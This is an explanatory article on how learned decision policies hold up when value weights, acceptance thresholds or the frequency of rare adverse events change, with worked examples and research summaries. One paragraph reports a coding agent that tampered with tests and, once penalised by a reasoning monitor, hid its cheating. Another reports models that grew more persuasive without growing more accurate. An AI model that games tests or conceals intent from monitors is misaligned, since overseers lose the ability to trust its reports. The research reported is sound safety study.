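# Robustness of learned decision policies to changes in value weights and rare adverse events

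## What a decision policy is and how it passes an evaluation

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat follows a simple policy written by an engineer. Training produces a learned policy by adjusting the rule, usually a neural network, until its actions score well. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, has produced policies that steer simulated cars, recommend drug doses in intensive care and let language models operate software tools. Before such a policy goes into use, its developers or a regulator evaluate it under assumptions about how much each kind of outcome counts and how often things go badly wrong. These assumptions are the nominal conditions. A policy is robust to the extent that it remains acceptable when real conditions differ from the nominal ones.

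Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard formal description. At step t the system is in a state sₜ, the policy π selects an action aₜ, and the environment responds with a new state. One complete run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), and its probability is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The factors marked π describe the policy, and the factors marked p describe its environment. Training sets only the π factors. If sensors begin to fail twice as often, the p factors change, and the same policy produces a worse mix of trajectories.

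### Scoring a run

To compare trajectories, someone has to put different outcomes on one scale. Value weights are the numbers that fix how much each kind of outcome counts. The resulting score is the utility of the trajectory:

U(τ) = w₁x₁(τ) + w₂x₂(τ) + …

Here x₁(τ) is the amount of one outcome in the run, for instance kilometres driven, and w₁ is its weight. Harmful outcomes get negative weights. The social network X uses a score of this kind for its feed. According to the marketing-news site PPC Land, the ranking system estimates the probability that a user will like, repost, block or report a post, and combines these probabilities using positive weights for likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks and reports. Weighted sums are common, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) also covers scoring functions that are only required to rise as each outcome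 improves.

Expected utility is the average score over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

E[U] = Σ p(τ) U(τ)

When utility is a weighted sum of outcomes, an evaluator can average the outcomes first and then apply the weights, so E[U] = w · V, where V lists the policy's average outcomes. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available policy under the same weights and conditions.

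Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a result below the optimum can still be beneficial, so regret, the distance from the optimum, cannot distinguish a mediocre outcome from a disaster. They propose using the value that people would get if they deployed no agent as a reference level. A second, much lower level is also needed, because even a robot that knocks over a vase falls short of the no-agent value.

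### Measuring the bad cases

An adverse event is an infrequent occurrence that causes large losses, such as a collision. Tail risk is the size and probability of the worst outcomes, as opposed to the average one, and two numbers describe it. The violation probability is the chance that a run ends at or beyond a fixed limit c:

p_viol = P(U(τ) ≤ c)

This number counts failures and ignores how far past the limit they go. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, covers the size. Let the loss be the negative of the utility, L = −U. CVaR is then the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes, with α equal to 5% unless stated otherwise:

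CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

In this formula, q(u) is the loss at the point a fraction u of the way down a list of all outcomes, sorted from worst to best. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) arrived at the same quantity in finance by averaging the worst 5% of a sample of results. They recommended it over value at risk, the measure banks then used, because value at risk is the loss at the 5% point and stays the same however bad the losses beyond that point are. A higher CVaR is worse here because it is applied to losses, but better in *Return Capping* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper that applies it to returns.

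Evaluations of AI agents have mostly reported neither number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that the dominant method is to report mean success rates, which count a formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure. In their tests of 15 language models, they compute a safety score from the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

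Multiplying probability by severity still gives an average. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. CVaR distinguishes the two agents only if α is small enough. Both average 0.2 over the worst 5% of tasks, but over the worst 1% the first averages 0.25 and the second averages 1.

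### Setting a threshold

An acceptance threshold is the highest violation probability or CVaR at which a policy may be used. Written with ε for the tolerated probability and κ for the tolerated tail loss, the rule is:

p_viol ≤ ε and CVaR ≤ κ

This form of the rule comes from *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, January 2026), a single-author preprint. It proposes evaluating AI systems with methods that are standard in financial and engineering risk management. A scenario generator draws a possible world, including any adverse events. The policy runs in that world, and the evaluator scores the trajectory. After many repetitions, the evaluator estimates expected utility, variance, violation probability and CVaR, each with a confidence interval. The evaluator rejects any policy over the threshold, whatever its expected utility, and chooses among the rest by expected utility. If no policy qualifies,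 the decision goes to a human or the system takes no action. Duffey stresses that every result holds only for the declared scenarios, weights and thresholds.

Duffey calls the choice of ε and κ an institutional decision. Other fields have made such decisions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For automated driving, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) compares the likelihood and severity of failures with a tolerable level of risk, an approach it also finds in international standards for vehicle electronics and medical devices. The UN and EU rules on automated vehicles use human driving performance as their baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) identifies a weakness in the UN regulation, which, unlike the EU act, does not tie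 the criterion to the conditions for which a vehicle is designed. A vehicle meant only for motorways and one meant for city streets face different hazards, so a single human average is a loose standard for either.

### Two policies over 20 steps

Duffey's worked example is small enough to solve by hand. A run lasts 20 steps and starts in normal conditions. Each step has a 2% chance of a permanent switch to adverse conditions. Policy A always takes an aggressive action and policy B always takes a cautious one. In a normal step, A earns 1.2 and B earns 1.0. In an adverse step, both lose 2, and A loses another 10 once, at the switch. A run violates the limit if its total is −40 or lower. Both policies use the same information and the same forecast of the switch, so no test of predictive accuracy could distinguish them.

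Everything in a run follows from one number, the first adverse step k. Before it come k − 1 normal steps, and from it onwards there are 21 − k adverse ones. The totals are therefore:

A: 1.2(k − 1) − 2(21 − k) − 10 = 3.2k − 53.2

B: 1.0(k − 1) − 2(21 − k) = 3k − 43

Without a switch, A totals 24 and B totals 20. The probability that the first adverse step is step k is 0.98^(k−1) × 0.02. The probability of no switch in 20 steps is 0.98^20, or 66.8%, so an event with a 2% chance per step occurs in about one run in three.

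| First adverse step | Probability | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | −50.0 | −40 |
| 2 | 1.96% | −46.8 | −37 |
| 3 | 1.92% | −43.6 | −34 |
| 4 | 1.88% | −40.4 | −31 |
| 5 | 1.84% | −37.2 | −28 |
| 20 | 1.36% | 10.8 | 17 |
| none | 66.76% | 24.0 | 20 |

The two policies have nearly the same expected utility, 8.80 for A and 8.86 for B. A finishes 4 points ahead of B whenever no switch occurs and 6 to 10 points behind whenever one does, and on average these differences nearly cancel.

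A violates the limit if the switch comes at any of the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. B violates it only if the first step is adverse, which has a probability of 2%, and its total is then exactly −40. If Duffey had set the limit at totals below −40, B would never violate it.

For CVaR, the worst 5% of runs are all those with k = 1 or k = 2, plus enough of those with k = 3 to fill the remaining 1.04 percentage points. A's average loss over these runs is (2 × 50 + 1.96 × 46.8 + 1.04 × 43.6) / 5 = 47.4. The same calculation for B gives 37.6.

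Duffey obtained his figures by simulating 200,000 runs of each policy, and they agree with the exact ones to within sampling error.

| | A, by hand | A, simulated | B, by hand | B, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.80 | 8.75 | 8.86 | 8.87 |
| Violation probability | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CVaR (worst 5%) | 47.4 | 47.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

Anyone who repeats the calculation with the CVaR formula printed in the preprint will get 46.8 for A instead of the 47.4 Duffey reports. The formula averages every run whose loss reaches the cut-off, and all runs with k = 3 tie there, so it includes 5.9% of runs instead of 5%. Duffey's figure matches the definition of Acerbi and Tasche, which trims the excess. Such ties are common when outcomes come from a limited set of scenarios, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* treats this case in general form.

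A test based only on average totals passes both policies if the pass mark is 8.8 or lower. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs could not reliably rank them either, because A's totals vary so much that the standard error of its average is about 0.76, more than ten times the difference between the two averages. Yet A violates the limit nearly four times as often as B, and its worst runs lose about 10 points more.

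B is also very slightly ahead on expected utility, so the example does not show that averages select the wrong policy. Cutting A's switch penalty from 10 to anything below 9.8 would put A ahead. Duffey describes another setting, in which an agent can act, hand over to a human or stop. The average favours the riskier policy there, but he gives no figures.

### What a pass depends on

From here on, a policy passes an evaluation if, under nominal conditions, its violation probability is at most ε and its CVaR is at most κ. Expected utility then ranks the policies that pass. Duffey rejects A and accepts B without giving values for ε and κ, but the verdict depends on them. If ε is 5% and κ is 40, B passes and A fails both limits. If ε is 10% and κ is 50, both policies pass. If ε is 1%, neither passes.

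A pass can stop being valid in three ways even if the policy stays the same. First, people may revise the value weights, which changes the scores of the runs but not the runs themselves. In the example, the outcomes are output (1.2 or 1.0 units per normal step), adverse steps and switch damage, with weights of 1, −2 and −10. A's average outcomes are 19.54, 3.71 and 0.33; B's are 16.29, 3.71 and 0. To get the new expected utilities, the evaluator only has to multiply these averages by the new weights and add the results. This is why the learning method in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) stores each policy with its average outcomes when the weights change. Tail measures take more work because the limit applies to each run's total, so the evaluator has to keep the individual runs and score every one again.

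Adverse events may also become more frequent or more severe. The old scores then no longer reflect current conditions, and the evaluator needs new runs or a way to reweight the old ones. Doubling the chance of a switch to 4% per step, for example, raises A's violation probability to 15%. Greater severity can have the same numerical effect as a change of weights. A switch penalty of 20 instead of 10 may mean that the damage has doubled, which someone can measure, or that people now mind the same damage twice as much, which is a judgement.

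Finally, the institution may change the threshold. Duffey notes that small changes in tolerance can produce large changes in the set of acceptable policies. For example, lowering ε from 2.5% to 1.5% makes B fail on the same runs that it passed before.

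## How a change in value weights undoes an accepted policy

A fixed policy in an unchanged environment has fixed average outcomes V, so its expected utility, E[U] = w · V, depends only on the value weights w. Raising one weight by 1 always changes expected utility by the average amount of that outcome. Expected utility is therefore a straight line when plotted against any single weight.

In the two-policy example, let d be the cost of the damage that A suffers at a switch, nominally 10. With the other weights at their nominal values, the two lines are:

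A: 12.12 − 0.332d

B: 8.86

A's line falls by 0.332 per point because 33.2% of runs contain a switch. The damage never occurs under B, so its line is flat. Someone who can choose between the policies does best with A up to the crossing and with B after it. The highest line at each weight forms the upper envelope, which is the best expected utility that any available policy attains. The best policy changes wherever the envelope has a kink.

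The kink marks the break-even weight, which can be calculated from a single step. In a step that begins in normal conditions, the aggressive action gains an extra 0.2 with probability 0.98 and loses d with probability 0.02. The expected gain equals the expected loss when 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.02d, which gives d = 9.8, just 2% below the nominal value. This break-even value holds only for a 2% switch rate.

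The ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights, so raising the weight on output from 1 to slightly more than 1.02 reverses it, just as cutting d does. The weight on adverse steps does not affect the ranking, because both policies average 3.71 adverse steps.

With more policies, the envelope has more kinks, but some policies never appear on it. For example, suppose a compromise policy gains 40% of A's extra output and incurs half of A's switch damage. It beats B only when d is below 7.8 and beats A only when d is above 11.8, so it is never the best of the three. Yet an institution might reasonably want it, because it has more output than B and less damage than A. This limitation of weighted sums is well known. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) list it as a drawback in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, although they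 use weighted sums themselves.

### Failures without any change in behaviour

A change in value weights can undo an accepted policy even if nothing else changes. The policy's score may fall, another policy may overtake it, or it may no longer meet an acceptance threshold.

Suppose people decide that an adverse step should subtract 3 points instead of 2. Each policy's value falls by 3.71 points, to 5.15 for B and 5.08 for A. B is still the better policy, so its regret remains zero. The loss is visible only when B is compared with a fixed reference, such as the value with no agent. If that value is 0, B becomes worse than no agent once an adverse step subtracts more than 4.39 points.

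Regret from choosing the wrong policy grows in proportion to the distance from the kink, where B overtakes A. A leads B by 1.6 points at d = 5 and by only 0.03 at d = 9.7. The ranking at the nominal weights is therefore fragile, but an operator who gets the weights slightly wrong loses almost nothing in expected utility.

Acceptance depends on the limits instead. At the nominal weights, the violation threshold ε sorts the policies as follows:

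| Violation threshold ε | Policies within the threshold |
|---|---|
| 7.8% or higher | A and B |
| from 2.0% to just under 7.8% | B only |
| below 2.0% | neither |

Both policies meet the CVaR limit κ if it is 47.4 or more, only B meets it if it is between 37.6 and 47.4, and neither meets it if it is lower.

Duffey states that a change in values can flip a policy's acceptance while its behaviour stays constant, but he gives no worked case. The example supplies one. B's total in a run is its number of normal steps minus the cost of its adverse steps, so the cost per adverse step determines which runs fall to the limit of −40:

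| Cost of an adverse step | B's expected utility | B's violation probability | B's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9.23 | 0% | 35.7 |
| 2.0 (nominal) | 8.86 | 2.0% | 37.6 |
| 2.1 | 8.49 | 2.0% | 39.5 |
| 2.2 | 8.12 | 4.0% | 41.4 |
| 2.4 | 7.38 | 5.9% | 45.3 |

As the cost weight rises, B's expected utility and CVaR change steadily, but its violation probability changes in jumps. The first jump comes when the weight reaches about 2.16, where a run that turns adverse at step 2 reaches −40. This 8% increase in one weight doubles B's violation probability but lowers its expected utility by less than 7%.

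Under the earlier limits of ε = 5% and κ = 40, only B passes at the nominal weights. If the cost of an adverse step rises by 6.3%, to 2.13, B's CVaR exceeds 40 and neither policy passes. The decision is much less sensitive to the cost of switch damage, d. A has the higher expected utility once d drops below 9.8, but it still fails until d reaches about 2.6, because its CVaR stays above 40. An evaluator who reports only the break-even weight of 9.8 would thus make the choice of B look far more sensitive to d than it is, and would miss that a small rise in the cost of an adverse step can overturn it.

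Unlike rankings, thresholds also depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight leaves B slightly ahead of A. But unless the limit of −40 is doubled too, it corresponds to −20 on the old scale, and B's violation probability rises from 2.0% to 13.2%.

Duffey's framework allows for uncertain weights by drawing a new set for each simulated run. Because expected utility is linear in the weights, averaging over the draws gives the same result as using the average weights. If the penalty for an adverse step is equally likely to be 1.6 or 2.4, B's expected utility remains 8.86, the same as with a fixed penalty of 2. But its violation probability rises to 2.9%, because the higher penalty adds more violations than the lower one removes. Averaging over uncertain weights can therefore hide both a possible reversal of the ranking and an increase in violation probability.

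### Retraining under the new weights

Developers may respond to new weights by retraining the policy. The average outcomes V then change along with the weights, and can do so abruptly.

The example shows this if the policy chooses between the aggressive and the cautious action at every step, before it can observe whether that step turns adverse. We also assume that the switch damage occurs only if the action at the switch is aggressive. Every normal step then presents the same choice, with a break-even weight of 9.8. The best policy is aggressive at all 20 steps just below that weight and cautious at all 20 just above it. At exactly 9.8, more than a million schedules of aggressive and cautious steps tie. Lowering d from 9.81 to 9.79 changes the best attainable expected utility by about 0.003 points but raises the best policy's violation probability from 2.0% to 7.8%.

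Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves general results about both halves of this pattern. The setting is a decision problem without a fixed end, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. The optimal value of an action, written Q*, is the expected discounted total from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. If no single-step reward changes by more than δ, then:

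largest change in Q* ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Let D be the largest change in the optimal value of any action. An action's value is its immediate reward, which changes by at most δ, plus γ times the best value available at the next step, which changes by at most D. Hence D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). Small changes in reward therefore produce limited changes in value, though these can be larger when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99, for example, a change of 0.01 in every reward can change the optimal values by up to 1 point.

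The choice of action has no such guarantee. Xu considers a state in which at least two actions tie for the best value, raises the value of one of them by a small amount η, and works out which rewards would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)η, which can be made arbitrarily small, yet the raised action is now the only best choice. To remain optimal, a policy that had selected another tied action must switch completely, and one that had randomised evenly between two tied actions must move half of its probability.

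The theorem concerns exact ties. For near-ties, the bound on values implies that if the best action's value exceeds every alternative's by more than 2δ/(1 − γ), no reward change of size δ can make another action best. If the gap is smaller, such a change may alter which action is best, but only if it favors an alternative over the current best action.

Applying the same bound twice shows that the old policy's regret under the new rewards is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so a policy that was optimal before a small change remains nearly optimal after it. Optimal behaviour can change abruptly even though the score barely changes. Such a change is dangerous when the competing actions differ in something that the score omits or weighs lightly, as A and B differ in violation probability.

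An outcome missing from the training reward is the limiting case, because its weight in training is zero. Xu splits the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its true value is the sum of its values on the two parts. If the policy can reach a state where training leaves an action tied for best, and that action does better than the policy's usual behaviour on the missing part, then the trained policy is strictly worse than optimal on the true reward, even though training succeeded.

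### Smoothing the jump

Entropy regularisation removes the discontinuity. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the best policy spreads probability across actions instead of putting it all on the top one. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ is a temperature that sets the size of the bonus. Xu proves that a reward change of at most δ then shifts the action probabilities in any state by at most δ / (2λ(1 − γ)) in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. Raising the temperature tightens this bound but makes the policy more random.

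Randomising between near-equal actions loses little utility on average but can make limit violations more frequent, as the example shows. With λ = 0.01, the probability of an aggressive action is 50.5% at d = 9.79 and 49.5% at d = 9.81, so the jump is gone. At the nominal d = 10, the probability is still 40%. The randomised policy's expected utility is only 0.03 points below B's, but it violates the limit in 4.3% of runs, more than twice B's rate. Under a threshold of 2.5%, B would pass and the randomised policy would fail.

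Language-model developers more often penalise departures from the model they started with. Xu notes that this penalty also breaks ties in favour of the policy closest to the original model. Whether that is the safer choice depends on the original model.

### How far the experiments support the theory

Xu tested sensitivity to rewards in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that also processes images. Xu trained it on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, using a separate reward model to score the answers to each kind. In one comparison, Xu trained two models on identical data but slightly modified the safety reward model for the second. In the other, Xu kept the reward models the same but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Xu reports large differences in both comparisons on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the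 training data.

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it closely. Xu does not report how large the change to the safety reward model was, so readers cannot compare it with the size of the shift. Xu also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much two models differ when nothing else has changed. Two software frameworks did yield comparable training curves and final performance, which is some reassurance. The theorem is about changes in rewards, but removing prompts changes only the data. The theorem also describes exact optima, while training stops at an approximate one. A closer test would change one reward by several known amounts, train several seeds at each, and measure how close in value the competing answers were before the change. Xu acknowledges that the framework lacks a systematic quantitative test.

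Xu also reinterprets earlier experiments by other groups, mostly involving larger changes. Fu and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for correct mathematical answers but not for following the user's other instructions. In the results that Xu reprints, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 13.6% to 28.4% correct, while the share of its answers that met every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This fits the missing-outcome account, but a loss of skill during training would produce the same pattern.

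How much a weight matters depends on the range of the outcome it multiplies. Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.0003 points for each token, or fragment of text, by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to control the length of its reasoning. Xu presents the deduction as a tie-breaker, but an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, almost a third of the value of being correct.

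A third experiment, by Baker and colleagues, shows that retraining may replace one fault with another. Their coding agent had learned to cheat by tampering with tests, so they retrained it with a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The retrained agent passed more tests honestly, but when it did cheat, its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu interprets this as a jump between strategies but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

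### Different weights in intensive care

An early medical study by Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, retrained policies under different outcome weights and, unlike Xu's experiment, repeated the runs. The policies chose treatment for sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors stabilise these patients with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses remain controversial. The study used the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients. At each time step, the policy chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions.

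The short-term baseline reward was the change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. Lu and colleagues compared it with long-term rewards that combined survival time with the severity of organ failure at the end of the stay, balanced by a constant C. At high values of C only survival time mattered, and at low values the severity of organ failure counted heavily for patients who lived more than a year.

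Every version of the long-term reward led to high fluid doses more often than the baseline did, and the recommendations varied considerably with C. At C = 100, the policy recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Clinicians could defend any of these weightings, and no one can tell from the records which is right.

Some of the variation came from the random starting point of training rather than from the value weights. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different starting points. Under the baseline reward, the five policies had similar estimated value but clearly different patterns of vasopressor use. Under the long-term rewards, the recommendations varied even more between runs. Part of the difference between two settings of C may therefore be chance, especially as the comparison used one selected run for each setting. The long-term versions also trained for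 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, to prevent overfitting, so they differ from the baseline in both reward and length of training.

Xu's near-ties would produce policies with similar values but different treatments. Limited data would too, since an estimate from past records may be unable to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Lu and colleagues lean towards limited data as the explanation. They suggest that the data did not constrain the problem enough and that the policies extrapolated to treatments that doctors rarely gave. Merely grouping the data into four-hour periods instead of one-hour periods raised the frequency of vasopressor use by 40%.

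The study compared recommended actions, not patient outcomes. No patient received treatment from these policies, and Lu and colleagues avoided ranking them by estimated outcomes because such estimates can have high variance and bias. The results show that reasonable weights can lead to different treatment recommendations, but not how many patients would have been harmed or helped. The policies were also not ready for acceptance, because they recommended vasopressors for patients with mild organ failure five to seven times as often as physicians gave them.

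### Rewards learned from data

In the two-policy example, someone wrote the weights down. Developers of language models often train a reward model on human judgements instead, so the weights are implicit and contain errors. Even a low average error on test data for the reward model does not guarantee that a policy trained on it will have low regret.

Suppose switch damage has a true penalty of 20 points. A developer collects 99% of runs from B and 1% from A, then fits a reward model that is correct except that it omits switch damage. A third of A's runs contain one 20-point error, spread over 20 steps. The average error across all runs is about 0.003 points per step, while a normal step earns at least 1 point. A scores 12.12 under the learned reward and B scores 8.86, so training selects A. A's true expected utility is 5.47, which gives a regret of 3.4. If only 0.1% of the runs came from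 A, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

The average error is low because the data contain few of the actions that the reward model gets wrong. Training then moves the policy towards those actions because the model overestimates their reward. A bound on the largest error would protect against this. If the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every action in every state, the resulting policy's regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), by the earlier argument for small changes in reward. Test data can support such a bound only where they cover the actions a new policy might take.

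Wen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in practice when they trained language models on human feedback and compared the evaluators' impressions with a reliable measure of correctness. The models became more persuasive but not more accurate. In the figures that Xu reproduces, performance as the evaluators judged it rose by 9.4 points, while actual performance fell by 1.8 points.

The same difficulty affects environment models, which predict what will happen after each action and let developers train a policy in simulation. A model fitted only to predict the total reward may get the total right because errors in its components cancel. Suppose a model predicts A's output correctly but overestimates adverse steps (4.37 instead of 3.71) and underestimates instances of switch damage (0.20 instead of 0.33). Its expected utility is still correct at the nominal weights, so checking that score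 would not reveal the errors. If the penalty for damage then doubles to 20, the model predicts a utility of 6.80 for A when the true figure is 5.47.

Fitting and checking each outcome separately avoids this error, because the weights are then applied only at the end. Rare outcomes remain a problem because the model has few examples of them, and raising the weight on a rare outcome magnifies any error in its estimate.

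### Policies that take the weights as input

Retraining after each revision is slow. An alternative is to make the weights an input to the policy. During training, the developer draws a new set of weights for each run and scores the run with them. After training, a user enters the desired weights, and the same network is supposed to behave suitably, even if the weights change halfway through a run. This method handles revised weights without retraining, provided that the policy responds to them.

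The upper envelope implies a simple test. Let V be the average outcomes of the best policy under weights w, and V′ those of the best policy under weights w′. Since each is at least as good as the other under its own weights, w · V ≥ w · V′ and w′ · V′ ≥ w′ · V. Adding the two inequalities gives:

(w − w′) · (V − V′) ≥ 0

If a user raises the weight on one outcome and leaves the other weights unchanged, an optimal policy cannot produce less of that outcome, so a policy that does is not optimal for the weights it receives.

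De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured this response in three games. They entered 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the return on that objective. A value of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means it always falls.

| Game | Rank correlation for each of three objectives |
|---|---|
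| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |

In Tetris, the weights worked as intended. When De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed them mid-game to reward only rotation, the policy soon rotated pieces much more often. In Snake, raising the weight on one objective tended to lower the return on that objective. The weights in these tests always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and even a perfect policy could show a correlation below 1 between weight and return. Over evenly spread weights, however, a perfect policy would not produce a strongly negative correlation, except through noise. The researchers suspect a problem in the design of that objective's reward. They tested only the best-performing of 30 trained agents for each game, so the results do not show how much responsiveness varies between training runs.

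Standard measures can miss the failure. One common measure takes many sets of weights, finds the highest-scoring of all the policy's results for each set, and averages these scores. This average height of the upper envelope assumes that someone always selects the right result, but a weight-conditioned policy has to make the selection itself. In the battle game, an ordinary policy with no weight input scored 2.31 on this measure, and the weight-conditioned policy scored 1.69. In Snake, the scores were 1.99 and 1.97. An evaluator relying on this measure would prefer a policy that ignores the user's weights.

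Better coverage of the possible trade-offs can even come with less control. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated city-planning problems in which a policy allocates resources to competing demands. They trained policies with a non-linear scoring rule, which can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. Their ordering score is a rank correlation between weights and results, rescaled to 0–1.

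In the hardest of the large problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, a simple network had an ordering score of 0.82, while a network designed for graph-structured data had 0.54. The graph network nevertheless covered the range of good trade-offs far better. Its hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes a policy's results match or exceed, was more than four times as large. These figures are averages over five training runs. If the ordering score is a linear rescaling of a correlation, 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08, so the policy with the best range of results barely responded to the weights meant to select among them.

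## How learning makes a policy depend on adverse events staying rare

Unlike the value weights, which people choose, the frequency of adverse events is a property of the environment. It determines what a policy learns in training and how much the policy loses in use.

### Scarce experience

If an adverse event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each training episode (one run of the task), it occurs once in 10,000 episodes on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) that it never occurs in them. In that case, training cannot correct the policy's response to the event, and the policy carries over whatever it learned in ordinary situations.

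To learn a good response to the event, the policy must also try that response when the event occurs, because reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the policy has tried and that scored well. If the event occurs about once in 10,000 episodes and the policy tries a good response in 1 of every 100 encounters, it gets a useful example about once in a million episodes.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a good response can become before training loses it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, works 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that a given lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails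 twice. The hammer becomes the better choice when this probability reaches about 44%, so a player should switch after two failures. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player doing this, then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed.

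When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the small probability that the models had assigned to the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had even odds of learning the response. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training, so the response could be learned, but not within the original budget. If the switch were ten times rarer still, the 35-group figure implies that even odds would require about 40 times the original budget.

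Related experience can partly make up for scarce direct experience. In one run, the model learned to switch tools at an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative, because it had learned at other obstacles to switch after a failure. So a policy may handle a rare event well if the event resembles more common ones. The exact thresholds apply to small models in a puzzle world, where the changed locks were fairly common and only the right response to them was rare.

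### Small weight in the average

Suppose the event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 subtracts 1,000 points from the score. It then lowers the average by 0.1 points per episode. A change in behaviour that exposes the policy to this loss but gains 0.2 points in every ordinary episode raises the average at that frequency, so training correctly favours it. Once the event becomes more common than about 1 in 5,000 episodes, the same behaviour lowers the average.

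Rare events also give training a noisy signal. Training uses a sample of episodes to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the network to raise the score. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that when only an event of probability p earns any reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode's estimate is at most √p. This is because the average signal shrinks in proportion to p, while its typical fluctuation shrinks only with √p. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is at most 0.01. Averaging over n independent episodes improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so the signal needs at least 10,000 episodes to match the noise.

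Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse a related case in which ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to whether an event is rare, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one from the rare events alone, where p is the probability of a rare event. Liu and Feng call the growth in variance exponential, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so an event ten times rarer means about ten times the variance. They add that the problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because safer vehicles meet fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

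The training method also affects how well a policy learns when significant events are rare. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compared PPO, a common gradient-based method, with an evolutionary method on a task of choosing partners for cooperation. As the share of significant events fell from 100% to 10%, the evolutionary method's performance dropped only slightly, while PPO fell further behind it. But 10% is a thousand times more common than 1 in 10,000, so the experiment does not show that evolutionary methods can cope with events that rare.

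### Selection in calm periods

Developers also choose between finished policies, and a calm record favours the exposed one. Duffey simulated the two-policy example only at a switch rate of 2% per step, but its expected utilities are easy to calculate at other rates:

| Switch rate per step | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| 2% | 8.8 | 8.9 |
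| 4% | −2.7 | 0.2 |

The policies score the same when the adverse event rate is 1 in 51, or 1.96%, because A's extra 0.2 points in normal steps then exactly offset the risk of losing 10. A developer who compares the policies at a 1% rate finds A ahead by 1.8 points and selects it. If the rate then rises to 4%, A's score falls by 18.6 points and B's by 13.9, which leaves A 2.9 points behind. If each rate holds half the time, B is better overall, with 7.1 points to A's 6.6, but a developer who tested only at the 1% rate would still select A.

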